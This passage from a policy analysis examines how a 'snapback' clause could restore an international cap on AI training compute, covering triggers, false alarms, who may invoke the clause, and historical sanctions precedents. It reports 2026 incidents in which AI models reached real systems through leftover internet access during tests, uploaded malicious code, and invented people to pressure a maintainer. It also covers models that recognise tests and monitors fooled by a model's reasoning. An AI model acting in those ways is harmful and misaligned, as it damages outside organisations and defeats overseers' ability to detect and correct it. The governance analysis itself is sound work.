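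Other estimates fall in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6-fold a year, or 9-fold when the calculation uses only the most efficiently trained models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2-fold to 6-fold. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes all stages of training, is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 60-fold figure is for catching up, meaning how quickly the computation needed to reproduce an ability falls once somebody has reached it. Progress at the frontier may be slower because developers there have no better model to learn from. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training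 computation. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a snapback, because 24 months of larger runs would leave behind models that others could distil. That is a reason to expect a rate above 3-fold.

There is also evidence that the rate is lower for small runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 at small scales and could account for an efficiency gain of less than 100-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the total gain over that period. Much of the remaining gain came from designs, such as the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the run. A developer under a low cap would miss some of that advantage.

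*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) likewise found fairly modest gains in runs of 10^19 FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, efficiency improved about 1.9-fold a year. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. But 10^19 FLOP is 100,000 times less than the old cap of 10^24, so these low rates are not a reliable guide to progress at the cap.

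More recent evidence points the other way. In September 2026, the AI company Magic reported matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading model with public weights, using about 50 times less computation. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the run used about half as much computation as GPT-3, which works out at about 1.6×10^23 FLOP. A fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed about six times as much.

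For the running example, the choice of rate makes an enormous difference:

| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Adjusted cap after 24 months | Time on sixteen H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 3.9×10^23 FLOP | about 9 months |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.1×10^23 FLOP | about 12 weeks |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.8×10^22 FLOP | about 3 weeks |
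| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10^22 FLOP | about a week |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 2.8×10^20 FLOP | about 5 hours |

The parties should agree on a rate, or on a body that will set it, before the resumption. Otherwise they would have to negotiate it during a crisis, which a snapback is supposed to avoid. It seems better to set the rate too high and forbid some harmless training than to set it too low and allow the models the clause was meant to prevent. A reasonable default is 10-fold.

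There is a limit, however, to how far the cap can be adjusted. If training efficiency improves 10-fold a year, the adjusted cap would fall to 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring. To keep the draft's hundredfold gap between that threshold and the cap, inspectors would have to monitor every run above 10^20 FLOP. A single H100 could complete a run of that size in about 28 hours, so no inspectorate could keep track of them all. The longer the resumption lasts, the less a cap in FLOP can restore, unless the parties also restrict research into more efficient training. Since so much of the efficiency gain comes from data, they would also have to restrict distillation and other ways of producing better training data.

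### Freezing the frontier

A freeze could forbid any training run larger than the largest one completed so far. Models would still improve, because developers could use better methods in runs of the same size.

Another option is to limit what training achieves. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. More efficient pretraining reaches a lower loss with the same compute, so a loss limit would not need the yearly adjustment that a FLOP cap does.

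A freeze on loss would miss a lot, though. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to do things like solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A freeze on loss in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

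Loss is also difficult to compare across companies. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, so their loss per piece looks lower. Companies could game the measure too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a company could surely build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z, and such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They favour a loss limit as one component among several, which seems right for a snapback too.

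The frontier may be advancing faster than it used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and much larger runs at once. If so, the pace may not last. But a freeze restored even a few months late could lock in a far more capable frontier than the states had expected.

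### What a snapback cannot reverse

Peter Barnett of MIRI set out in *The Closing Window* how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. The paper lists fifteen pathways in four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Subverted chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | |
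| Strength of training thresholds | | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling |
| Dangerous models | | | Developing them; releasing them; releasing models that can run autonomously |
| Political feasibility | Company influence; states refusing verification; weak deterrence and enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

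Distributed training spreads a run across many small sites, which are harder to find than one large data centre. Inference scaling makes a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each task.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the pattern is plausible. Governments can renegotiate inspections or stand up to companies, but they can't make people forget an algorithm or be sure of finding every copy of a file. A snapback clause mainly helps with the political problems, all of which would be at least somewhat recoverable without it. It cannot reverse any of the five problems rated almost impossible to undo, three of which concern the models that larger training runs might produce.

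Barnett uses "catastrophically dangerous" to cover models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to develop such models, and models that somebody could modify to do either. If companies trained such a model during the resumption, ordering them to delete it would not solve the problem. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy. Ordinary training also spreads copies across many chips and saves numerous checkpoints.

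Tamper-proof logs would help, but a company or a spy might still extract the weights by measuring the chips' physical behaviour. Nobody has a method for proving to another state that no copy remains. Even if both states in the running example truthfully announced that they had deleted their dangerous models, neither would have much reason to believe the other.

A hidden copy would also be easy to run. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The MIRI draft requires registration only for clusters with more computing power than sixteen H100s, which together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, just about enough to hold one terabyte of weights. Inspectors might therefore never find the finished model, even if they could easily spot a new 10^26 run.

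If a company had published a dangerous model's weights, the restored cap would still stop larger training runs, but thousands of people might already have the model. They could adapt it with a little further training or use it to train smaller models. A model that could copy itself and acquire its own computing power would be even harder to contain. *The Closing Window* cites a RAND report that considers measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet, and even those might fail.

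Models that automate AI research would undermine the cap in a different way. A training cap does not limit running models, so they could still look for more efficient training methods. If they raised the yearly factor from 10 to 100, the cap would weaken as much in one year as it otherwise would in two. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an extreme case where software improves itself so quickly that limits on hardware become irrelevant.

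Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed past algorithmic advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. If this remains true, restoring a low cap would slow the search for ways around it. It would be unwise to depend on that slowdown, since better data might offer another route and the largest training runs after the resumption would already have tested many ideas.

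### What must stay in place during the resumption

A return is possible only if some controls continue while the higher cap is in force. At a minimum, the parties would need to:

- Keep track of AI chips. Barnett recommends location checks that owners cannot turn off, and cloud access in place of direct sales to small buyers. If registration lapsed for 24 months, a state could lawfully collect chips that inspectors would later struggle to find.
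- Secure the weights of large models from the first checkpoint. Surveillance that starts after a run has finished cannot show that nobody copied the weights earlier.
- Keep inspections and reporting going. Companies would have to report new capabilities and incidents, and the inspectors' mandate should not depend on a fresh vote, as the monitoring of Iran did.
- Forbid the release of weights above a set level of ability. Tests of ability are unreliable, so the rule could also cover every model trained above the old cap.

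Registration has to count memory as well as computing power. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a loophole in the original draft that would let a cheater link thousands of small, unregistered clusters. MIRI closed it by also requiring registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. In its simulations, a secret frontier-scale run would then need five times as many sites and cost nearly twice as much.

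All of this assumes that the larger runs do not immediately produce a catastrophically dangerous model. Raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP in one jump is a big gamble, and tenfold steps would be safer. Barnett warns that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, so governments may recognise one only after passing it. Even a clause that restored the limit within a day would not undo the damage then. That also gives a cautious state a reason to hesitate before lifting the cap at all.

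Under these conditions, the states would have lifted the main restriction. Companies could train with a hundred times more computation than before and sell access to the results. A company that wants to publish its weights, or a university that wants an unregistered rack of chips, could still fairly complain that the limits never really ended. Barnett expects that preserving the option of restraint would impose "relatively small costs today".

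That is believable for tracking chips and inspecting large data centres. It is less convincing for the ban on releasing weights, which would stop people from studying or adapting the best models on their own machines for as long as the clause lasted. The states might reasonably decide that open release is worth more to them than the ability to go back. They could still keep a snapback for future training runs, but it would not cover models whose weights they had already allowed to be released.

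## Choosing what sets the clause off

Once the two states in the running example have settled which limit would return, they must agree on what would trigger its return. Under the Iran deal, one participant's belief that another had committed "significant non-performance" was enough. States that would be shutting down their own companies' largest training runs will probably want a more exact trigger.

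### Breaches and hazards

A breach trigger sets off the clause when someone breaks an obligation, such as by running a training run above the new cap of 10^26 FLOP, while a hazard trigger sets it off in response to the danger itself.

Breach triggers are easier to write, because the agreement already contains the rule and inspectors only have to establish whether a state has broken it. They may also deter cheating, at least by a state that values the higher cap. But a breach can be trivial. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, a run of 1.01×10^26 would break it and be about as safe as a lawful run. More seriously, breach triggers miss dangerous models that companies have trained lawfully.

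Hazard triggers cover those models, but the hazard is hard to prove without an agreed measure of danger, especially because the company that built a model usually holds most of the evidence.

| Trigger | Kind | What somebody would measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation result above a capability line | Hazard | Results on agreed tests of dangerous abilities | Tests become too easy, and models may notice that they are in one |
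| Serious incident | Hazard | Harm done, or systems entered without permission | Often only the developer knows |
| Loss of monitoring access | Breach | Days since inspectors last had full access | Innocent faults can look like obstruction |
| Undeclared training run | Breach | Power use, chip records, whistleblowers' accounts | The size of a hidden run is hard to estimate |
| Stolen weights | Hazard, or breach if a party stole them | Records of data leaving secure servers | The victim may find out late and prefer to keep quiet |

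OpenAI already uses a capability line in its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach the "Critical" level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and building working attacks on them without human help. That describes a real danger, but experts have to judge what counts as "many" or "well-defended".

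A plain count of incidents would be useless as a trigger. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, more than one a day, and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. The clause would have to define a serious incident and specify whether an incident counts if a person told the model to cause it.

Loss of monitoring access is probably the easiest trigger to apply, because inspectors know when they cannot get in. The parties could allow a fixed number of days for repairs. In Iran, inspectors lost their access piece by piece over several years, so the clause should list everything inspectors need and start counting those days as soon as any of it is lost.

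Theft of model weights is an awkward trigger. Restoring the cap would not recover the stolen copy, and the state that reported the theft would be asking to halt its own companies' larger training runs. The trigger makes more sense if the other state stole the weights, since the theft would also be evidence that that state meant to cheat.

### How automatic the return should be

At one extreme, the clause takes effect automatically when a measured number crosses a threshold. For example, if inspectors have had no access for 30 days, the old cap applies on day 31. No official has to be willing to invoke the clause, so companies have no one to lobby. But a numerical trigger can't account for anything its drafters failed to foresee, and people can manipulate whatever it measures.

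The parties could instead rely on a finding of fact by a named body. If the body found, for example, that a state had trained a model above the cap, or that a model could build cyberweapons unaided, the limit would return without a further decision. Such a body can dismiss a faulty sensor reading or a faked document, but it needs time and access to evidence, and both states will care a great deal about who makes the finding.

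A political judgement is the most flexible trigger, because governments could respond to a danger nobody had thought to list. But they could also ignore an obvious danger because their economies had come to depend on the larger models, or invoke the clause over an unrelated dispute.

Germany tried an automatic snapback with a numerical trigger in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 3 March, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the heads of the sixteen state governments agreed to relax restrictions, with an "emergency brake". The earlier restrictions would return if a region recorded more than 100 new infections per 100,000 people over seven days and stayed above that level for three days. But each state had to write the brake into its own regulations. Brandenburg first set its threshold at 200, and North Rhine-Westphalia let districts above 100 keep shops open to customers with a negative test.

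The federal parliament then passed a law that took the decision away from the states. From 23 April, restrictions including a night-time curfew applied automatically in any district that had been above 100 for three days, and they ended after five working days below it. The law expired on 30 June.

National incidence fell from about 165 when the law took effect to below 10 by the end of June, but it is hard to say how much the law contributed. Vaccination was speeding up and the weather was warming. Statisticians at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich pointed out the virus's reproduction number had started falling before the law applied. An expert committee that reviewed the pandemic measures for the government in 2022 found the data too poor to isolate the effect of most individual restrictions.

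The law did fix the uneven application, which is the more relevant result for a snapback. It could because a federal parliament can overrule Brandenburg. No legislature can overrule two AI superpowers, so the number they agreed on would trigger the clause automatically only as long as both governments let it.

The number also soon became outdated. As more people were vaccinated, 100 infections led to fewer hospital admissions, and in September 2021 parliament made hospital admissions the main measure instead.

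### Which triggers would have fired in 2026

Several events in 2026 provide a rough test of these triggers. No training cap existed to restore, but the table supposes that a snapback clause was in force.

| Event | When it happened | When evidence emerged | Whose evidence | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems during a test | January | August | Anthropic | Serious incident |
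| Three other Claude models do the same | From April | 24 July | Anthropic | Serious incident |
| Two models act against real people and organisations in a UK government test | 25–28 July | 28 July | UK AI Security Institute | Serious incident |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | About two months later | Anthropic | None, or late reporting |
| OpenAI's Astra model reaches the company's "Critical" level | By early August | 7 August, confirmed 1 September | OpenAI | Capability line |
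| Anthropic's models may have passed its early warning threshold for automated AI research | By 15 July | 5 November | METR, using Anthropic's data | Capability line |

None of these events involved a broken training limit, an excluded inspector or stolen weights, so none would have set off a clause with only breach triggers.

Another company's accident led Anthropic to discover the intrusions by Claude, its family of models. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet.

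In the incidents Anthropic found, Claude was attempting exercises that required it to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen real systems ran it. The models entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

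An incident trigger would therefore have fired about three months late for the April case and seven months late for the January one, and it would have relied entirely on the developer's evidence.

The trigger's wording would also have mattered. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had run further experiments and concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue the task. A trigger defined as unauthorised access to real systems could have fired on 30 July, when Anthropic published the first three cases, whereas one that required misaligned behaviour could not have fired until the September assessment.

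The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected its incident much sooner. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all but two of them by Mythos 5.

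Here a trigger could have fired within three days, based on a government's evidence. Whether it should have is less clear, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so a trigger that required actual harm would not have fired. A trigger based on behaviour seems better for a training cap, because an alert maintainer stopped the malicious code, and the next maintainer might be less careful.

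In the much smaller Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). No government would restore a training cap over such an incident, but the delay is a problem for any duty to report incidents. If the reporting deadline ran from the day a company discovered an incident, a company that took two months to notice one would break no rule. If it ran from the incident itself, companies would have a reason to search harder, but also to say nothing once they had missed the deadline.

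The standard of proof in a trigger can change when it fires, as the case of OpenAI's Astra model shows. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had been holding back. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level. A trigger worded "cannot rule out" would have fired before the restart, but one worded "meets the threshold" would not have fired until after it.

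The same question of proof determines whether a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, would have set off the clause. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, but they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A trigger that required developers to prove safety would therefore have fired on 20 October, but not one that required proof of danger. Requiring proof of safety is more cautious, but it might keep the old cap in force permanently because, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring the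 risk of losing control of AI.

METR's October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. In November, METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A foreign government would have had to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence, and few governments would halt their own companies' training on that basis.

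### False alarms and missed dangers

Even a well-run test will sometimes be wrong. Suppose AI systems have a 5% chance of posing a real danger in any given year, and a test catches 80% of real dangers but gives a false alarm in 10% of safe years.

Over 1,000 such years, 50 would be dangerous and the test would catch 40 of them. Of the 950 safe years, 95 would bring a false alarm. That makes 135 alarms, of which 95, or about 70%, would be wrong. In general:

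share of alarms that are false = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + sp]

Here p is the yearly chance of danger, s is the share of dangers the test catches, and f is the false alarm rate in safe years. Most alarms are false because safe years are much more common than dangerous ones. The share of false alarms depends heavily on p, and nobody knows its real value. If p were 20%, only a third of alarms would be false.

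An alarm with a 70% error rate may still be worth acting on. Restoring the cap after every alarm would be worthwhile if averting a real danger did more than about 2.4 times as much good as a needless return did harm (95 ÷ 40). For a danger that could kill millions of people, it surely would. False alarms also create a political problem, because governments that had halted their largest training runs for nothing might refuse to do it again. In the running example, if both years after the resumption were safe, there would be a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

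A second, equally good test could confirm the first before the limit returned. The result depends on whether the two tests tend to make the same mistakes:

| Rule | Dangers caught | False alarms in safe years | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| Both tests must agree, independent errors | 64% | 1% | 23% |
| Both tests must agree, overlapping errors | 72% | 5% | 57% |
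| Either test is enough, independent errors | 96% | 19% | 79% |

The row for overlapping errors assumes that the confirming test repeats half of the first test's false alarms and catches 90% of the dangers the first test caught. If the tests always erred together, the confirming test would add nothing and the figure would return to 70%.

Requiring two independent tests to agree removes most false alarms, but it raises the share of real dangers the clause misses from 20% to 36%. As a compromise, one alarm could trigger a brief pause, and the old cap would return only if the second test confirmed the alarm. A false alarm would then interrupt training for a few weeks.

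Independent tests may be hard to find, though. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the 2026 intrusions. Those that read the model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A second monitor that read the same reasoning could easily have made the same mistake. METR's October review had a similar weakness, since any error in Anthropic's report could carry over into it.

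Models that recognise tests are a bigger worry, because they might behave well in all of them. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation with two newer models, they took harmful actions much less often, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they notice that they are being tested. To confirm a test result, evidence from outside the laboratory, such as records of a model's behaviour in ordinary use, would probably be more useful than another laboratory test.

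### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow roughly tenfold in a year, or a hundredfold over the 24 months of the running example.

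Public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. If the trend continued, they would cross a line at 54 hours in less than four months and one at 270 hours in a year. A line they would take 24 months to reach would have to be at about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The trend developed without a training cap, so progress might be slower before training resumes, but larger runs could speed it up again afterwards.

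A threshold that marks a real danger should trigger the clause however soon models reach it. If models became able to automate AI research within four months of the resumption, the clause should take effect then. But a time horizon is only a proxy for danger. Better defences or monitoring could make a model with a 270-hour time horizon safe to use, much as vaccination changed how much danger 100 infections indicated in Germany. If ordinary progress crossed the threshold every few months, governments would also come under pressure to keep raising it.

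Measurements are least reliable near the frontier, where a trigger has to rely on them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's early 2026 estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, which was about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the trigger had been set at 24 hours, nobody could have shown whether the model had crossed it. In June, METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities.

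Named benchmarks also go out of date. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 more recent flaws. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had also become too easy. A clause that named a particular test and score would probably be obsolete before anyone used it. The parties would do better to describe the dangerous ability and let a technical body replace the tests. The old tests would need to remain valid until they were replaced, because otherwise a state could disable the trigger by blocking the new ones.

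### Rushing, hiding and staging

People change their behaviour when they expect a trigger. Stock exchanges have studied this because many use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move by a set amount. In a 1994 theoretical paper, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued that traders who fear a halt will trade earlier, which moves prices towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect.

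The evidence for a magnet effect, in which prices move faster toward a limit as they near it, is mixed. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay found in 2003 that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange sped up as they approached the upper daily limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall and a closure for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market hit the 7% limit within about two minutes of reopening from the first halt, and regulators suspended the system that evening, after four trading days. Panic about the economy might have caused the same fall without a circuit breaker. American exchanges and brokers examined the four halts of March 2020 and found little sign of a magnet effect.

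AI developers would have a stronger reason to rush than traders do. A trader who sells early avoids being stuck for fifteen minutes or a day, while a company that finishes a training run before the cap returns may keep the model for good, since most versions of the restored limit leave finished models in use. A large cluster could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about twelve days, so a few weeks' warning would be enough time to complete one. The parties could remove much of the incentive by banning new large runs as soon as a formal assessment began and applying the restored limit to any model finished during the assessment.

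Hiding is harder to prevent. A company could delay testing a model it expected to cross the threshold, or train it at an undeclared site. It could also stop looking for incidents. Anthropic searched its records and published what it found in 2026, when the main risk was embarrassment. It might have been less willing if publication could have stopped large training runs in two countries. Milder terms for companies that report their own incidents would help, as would treating concealment as a breach that brings the cap back for longer.

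Some people may also have a reason to set off the trigger themselves. Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep limits in place could deliberately cause AI-related incidents to prevent a relaxation. After a relaxation, the same tactic could bring the limits back, and a state that had fallen behind would have the most to gain from it.

Such a state might not need to fake an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs in AISI's test, although nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. In one of Anthropic's simulated exercises, which could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. A government could therefore switch off the safeguards, set an impossible task and repeat it until it had an alarming but genuine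 record. Asking another laboratory to reproduce the incident would expose a forgery, but not a real result from a test designed to produce it. The parties would have to agree beforehand which test conditions count, and they could not make them too gentle, because AISI found the behaviour by using permissive ones.

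## Choosing who may invoke the clause and who may block it

Unless the limit returns automatically, somebody has to give notice that a trigger has fired. In the running example, that could be any state in the agreement, either of the two leading states, several states together, a technical body or that body's director. Any of them could restore the old cap without good reason, or fail to give notice when the larger models had become dangerous. The parties also have to decide who, if anyone, can block the limit's return once notice is given.

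### How each invoker could fail

If any party can invoke the clause, a real danger will probably be reported, because only one government has to take it seriously. Everyone might still stay silent if the two leading states put enough pressure on the rest. The rule could also be abused, because most countries have no companies that train models anywhere near 10^26 FLOP and would lose little if the old cap returned. The government of such a country could threaten to invoke the clause unless it got cheaper chips or a trade deal. It could also invoke the clause as a favour to a larger state that preferred not to act openly.

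The two leading states would lose more by invoking the clause, since it would halt their own companies' largest runs. But whichever of the two had fallen behind would lose less, and it might invoke the clause just to stop its rival from extending its lead. The state in the lead might say nothing about a danger it had found in its own models. If both economies had come to depend on the larger models, both states might fail to act.

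If several states have to invoke the clause together, a single government can't misuse it, although a bloc of allies still can. Finding partners takes time, and companies that heard about the talks could hurry to finish their training runs. A government with secret evidence would have to share it with the others or ask them to take its word.

A technical body would have no companies of its own and would know more about training runs than most governments. But its staff might see danger too readily because their job is to look for it, or they might rely too heavily on one state's intelligence. The body might also stay silent because its experts disagreed or it feared for its funding. In the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, the members of the governing council fund the technical body and must agree on its budget. The council initially consists of the United States and China, the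 two states the body is meant to restrain, so either could hold up its funding.

A director acting alone could respond within hours, but a government would have to bribe, threaten or mislead only one person. The director might also keep quiet to protect their career. The Director-General in the November draft serves four years and can serve four more if the council agrees, so either power could refuse a second term to a director who had annoyed it.

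### The Yugoslav sanctions that no official restored

The UN Security Council gave officials this kind of power in the 1990s. In September 1994, *Resolution 943 (1994)* suspended some of the sanctions on the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) for an initial 100 days, allowing passenger flights, a ferry to Italy, and sporting and cultural exchanges. This was in return for Yugoslavia closing its border with Bosnia to everything except humanitarian goods, which it had done to press the Bosnian Serbs to accept a peace settlement.

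The Secretary-General had to report every thirty days on whether the border closure was still working. If he reported that it was not, the sanctions would return on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise.

The Council used the same device on a much larger scale in Resolution 1022 (1995), adopted by fourteen votes with one abstention the day after the parties to the Bosnian war initialled the Dayton peace agreement. This time the suspension was indefinite, and either of two officials could end it: the High Representative, who oversaw the civilian side of the peace, or the commander of the international military force. If either reported to the Council that Yugoslavia or the Bosnian Serb authorities were "failing significantly to meet their obligations", the sanctions would return on the fifth day after the report unless the Council decided otherwise.

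This was a reverse vote, twenty years before the Iran deal. Michael Scharf points out in *The Tools for Enforcing International Criminal Justice in the New Millennium* that it avoided an almost certain Russian veto on restoring the sanctions.

The officials had many violations to report. The peace agreement required the parties to cooperate with the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. According to the tribunal's annual report (United Nations, 1996), the Bosnian Serb authorities had not carried out any of the scores of arrest warrants sent to them. Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić, both under indictment for genocide, had remained in official posts, which the agreement forbade. In April 1996, the tribunal's president, Antonio Cassese, called for the sanctions to return if this did not change very soon. Otherwise, he said, the world would look "toothless and impotent in the face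 of defiance", as RFE/RL reported.

Neither the High Representative, Carl Bildt, nor the force commander, Admiral Leighton Smith, ever sent the report. Scharf gives three reasons:

- They could restore all the sanctions or none, which made the step psychologically hard to take.
- The resolution did not say whether refusing to hand over suspects counted as a significant failure.
- The power belonged to two people who were unlikely to use it. Bildt had been the European Union's mediator and, in Scharf's view, tended to give way to the Bosnian Serbs, while Smith had little enthusiasm for the tribunal.

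Scharf wanted much tougher enforcement of the tribunal's orders, and he judges the two men harshly. The Los Angeles Times' *Bildt Got What He Asked for From Karadzic but Not What He Expected* reports that Bildt's defenders said divided governments had handicapped him. The commander also could not write directly to the Council. His report had to go through "the appropriate political authorities", where a government that disliked it could presumably have held it up.

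The threat had some effect while it lasted. In June 1996, the governments overseeing the peace declared in the Peace Implementation Council's *PIC Florence Conclusions* that the sanctions would return if necessary. Facing that threat, Karadžić signed his presidential duties over to a deputy at the end of the month, though the document left him as head of his party and contained no commitment to the tribunal. Bildt (1996), in *Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement*, credited heavy pressure, including possible penalties, with the release of most registered prisoners.

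After Bosnia held elections in September, the Council ended the sanctions for good on 1 October 1996, and the officials' power ended with them. New sanctions would then have needed an ordinary resolution. Scharf thought the Council could never have passed one, because the old sanctions had cost Russia about $2 billion and Russia was already rebuilding its trade with Yugoslavia. In February 1999, Yugoslavia announced that it would never hand over three officers whom the tribunal had charged over the killing of 260 unarmed men near Vukovar.

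Resolution 1022 let the officials stay silent indefinitely. A duty like the one in Resolution 943 might have helped, since it required the Secretary-General to report every month, whether the news was good or bad. An AI clause could require the technical body to certify every month that no trigger had fired, and treat a missing certificate as a notice. It could also give a director the option of a partial return, such as lowering the cap from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, which would be easier to use than an all-or-nothing power.

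### The Haitian sanctions that did return

In Haiti's case, the Council kept the decision to restore sanctions for itself. Resolution 861 (1993) suspended them on 27 August 1993, after a new prime minister took office under an agreement between Haiti's president and the head of its armed forces. The Council confirmed "its readiness" to end the suspension if the Secretary-General reported that the Haitian authorities were not complying in good faith, but such a report would not end it automatically.

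It did so 47 days later, when all fifteen members voted for Resolution 873 (1993). Three days later, Resolution 875 (1993) called on states to enforce the oil and arms embargo by halting ships bound for Haiti.

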